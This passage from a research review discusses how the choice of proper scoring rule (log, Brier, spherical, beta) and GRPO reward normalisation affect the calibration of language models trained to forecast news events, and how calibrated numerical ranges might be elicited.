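A model that forecasts events can't raise its score by giving wrong answers, because it can't influence what happens. Developers can therefore use a proper score as the whole reward, as *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did with the Brier score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of score matters.

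The experiment used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and yes-or-no questions drawn from the news, such as whether annual US inflation would be at least 4% in the March 2026 report. The model read summaries of articles published before a cutoff date and forecast events 7 to 90 days ahead. There were 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions, and the event happened in a little over a quarter of them. Training used 200 batches of 32 questions, less than one full pass through the training set, so the model had little chance to memorise outcomes.

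Turtel and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model with each of five proper scores. Two were the log and Brier scores. The third was the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast. The other two came from the beta family, which lets a developer choose where on the probability scale errors are penalized most. One put most weight on low probabilities and the other on probabilities near 50%. The table gives results for five forecasts per test question.

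| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta score weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta score weighted towards the middle | 0.173 | 0.095 |

For comparison, someone who forecast 28.5% for every question, the share of test events that happened, would have had a Brier score of 0.204.

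All five scores are best on average when the model reports its true belief, but the one weighted towards probabilities near 50% barely improved calibration. Its weight at 10% is less than a thousandth of its weight at 50%, so it barely penalises a forecast of 5% that should have been 15%. Many of these events were unlikely, so such errors mattered. A model that minimised the score perfectly would still get low probabilities right, but 200 batches of training are too few to reach that minimum.

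Taking the median of five forecasts from the untrained model improved its Brier score to 0.179, about a third as much as training on the Brier score did. But its calibration error was still 0.107, so reducing the random variation in its forecasts did little for calibration.

The main comparison used only one training run per score, so chance may explain the smaller differences. In an appendix, Turtel and colleagues report three runs each for the log and Brier scores. The calibration error averaged 0.043 with the log score and 0.066 with the Brier score, although the worst log run (0.063) was no better than a typical Brier run. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score in the main comparison, but over three runs the models trained on the log score did slightly better on this measure. The models also wrote answers of very different lengths, so they didn't all use the same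 amount of computation.

### Why the rewards were not divided by their spread

Turtel and colleagues used GRPO without dividing the rewards by their standard deviation. Under a proper score, a model does best on average by stating the probability it believes, but only if the penalties keep their relative sizes, and the division changes those sizes from one group of rollouts to the next. They also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because training would then have had to balance good forecasts against staying close to that model.

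This is the same division that made Bereket and Leskovec's gene forecasts overconfident. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. They proved that, with large groups, dividing has the same effect as replacing the true chance of each outcome with a distorted one:

distorted chance of an outcome ∝ true chance / spread of the rewards when that outcome occurs

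For example, suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the rewards vary three times as much when it doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by this spread gives the two outcomes weights of 0.80 and 0.20/3 = 0.067, so training pushes the forecast towards 92% instead of 80%. With other spreads, dividing can make forecasts less confident or make them favour the less likely outcome.

Ye and colleagues' results matched this analysis. Dividing by the standard deviation made the models' probabilities worse but hardly changed how often their top choice was right. Without this division, training improved the Brier score of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so the numbers are larger. Part of the improvement came from the model finding better evidence in its own searches,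 not from judging the evidence better.

### Whether better probabilities lead to wider ranges

None of these experiments asked models for ranges before and after training, and there appears to be no published test of whether this kind of training widens them. Even some forecasting tests have no questions with numerical answers. *OpenForecaster*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on news questions, did well on 86 questions from the FutureX forecasting benchmark, but none of them asked for a number.

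Training a model to state the probability that it is right could plausibly improve its ranges too. ConfTuner's training on percentages also improved confidence expressed in words, and Epstein and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's token probabilities implied wider ranges than the ones it stated. But the evidence from people is discouraging. In Kelly and Mandel's course, the analysts who improved most on true-or-false questions were no more likely than others to improve on intervals, and people who had used Winman, Hansson and Juslin's evaluation procedure went back to narrow ranges afterwards. Training might produce a model that gives a narrow 90% range and then, if asked, correctly says it has a 50% chance of containing the truth.

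The probability of being exactly right also gives little information about how wide a range should be. Almost any estimate of Spain's population will be wrong by at least a few people, so a model could state 0% confidence and be perfectly calibrated whether its typical error was 1% or 50%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* comes a little closer to addressing this by training a model to give several answers with a probability for each. But for numerical questions, those answers would have to be ranges, like the bins Khan and colleagues used for the speed of programs.

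Developers could use a model's probabilities to build ranges even if its stated ranges stayed narrow. They could ask for the chance that Spain has fewer than 40 million people, then try other thresholds until they found the two that the model gives 5% and 95%, which form a 90% range. If each question halves the interval being searched, seven questions per bound narrow it to less than 1% of its starting width. The model might answer inconsistently, for example by giving "fewer than 40 million" a higher probability than "fewer than 45 million".

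Threshold questions would also be suitable for training. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every threshold, so training on the Brier score with thresholds spread evenly over the possible values is equivalent, on average, to training on the CRPS. Turtel and colleagues' question about inflation already has this form, but training would require many thresholds for each quantity, including extreme ones.

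The choice of score would matter most at those extremes. If a model assigns a 5% chance to the truth lying beyond each bound, but the real chance is 10%, its 90% ranges will contain the truth only 80% of the time. The Brier score penalizes this error by 0.0025 per question, the same as an estimate of 45% when the real chance is 50%. The log score penalizes it about four times as much as that error in the middle, so it creates a stronger incentive to get the ends of the ranges right.
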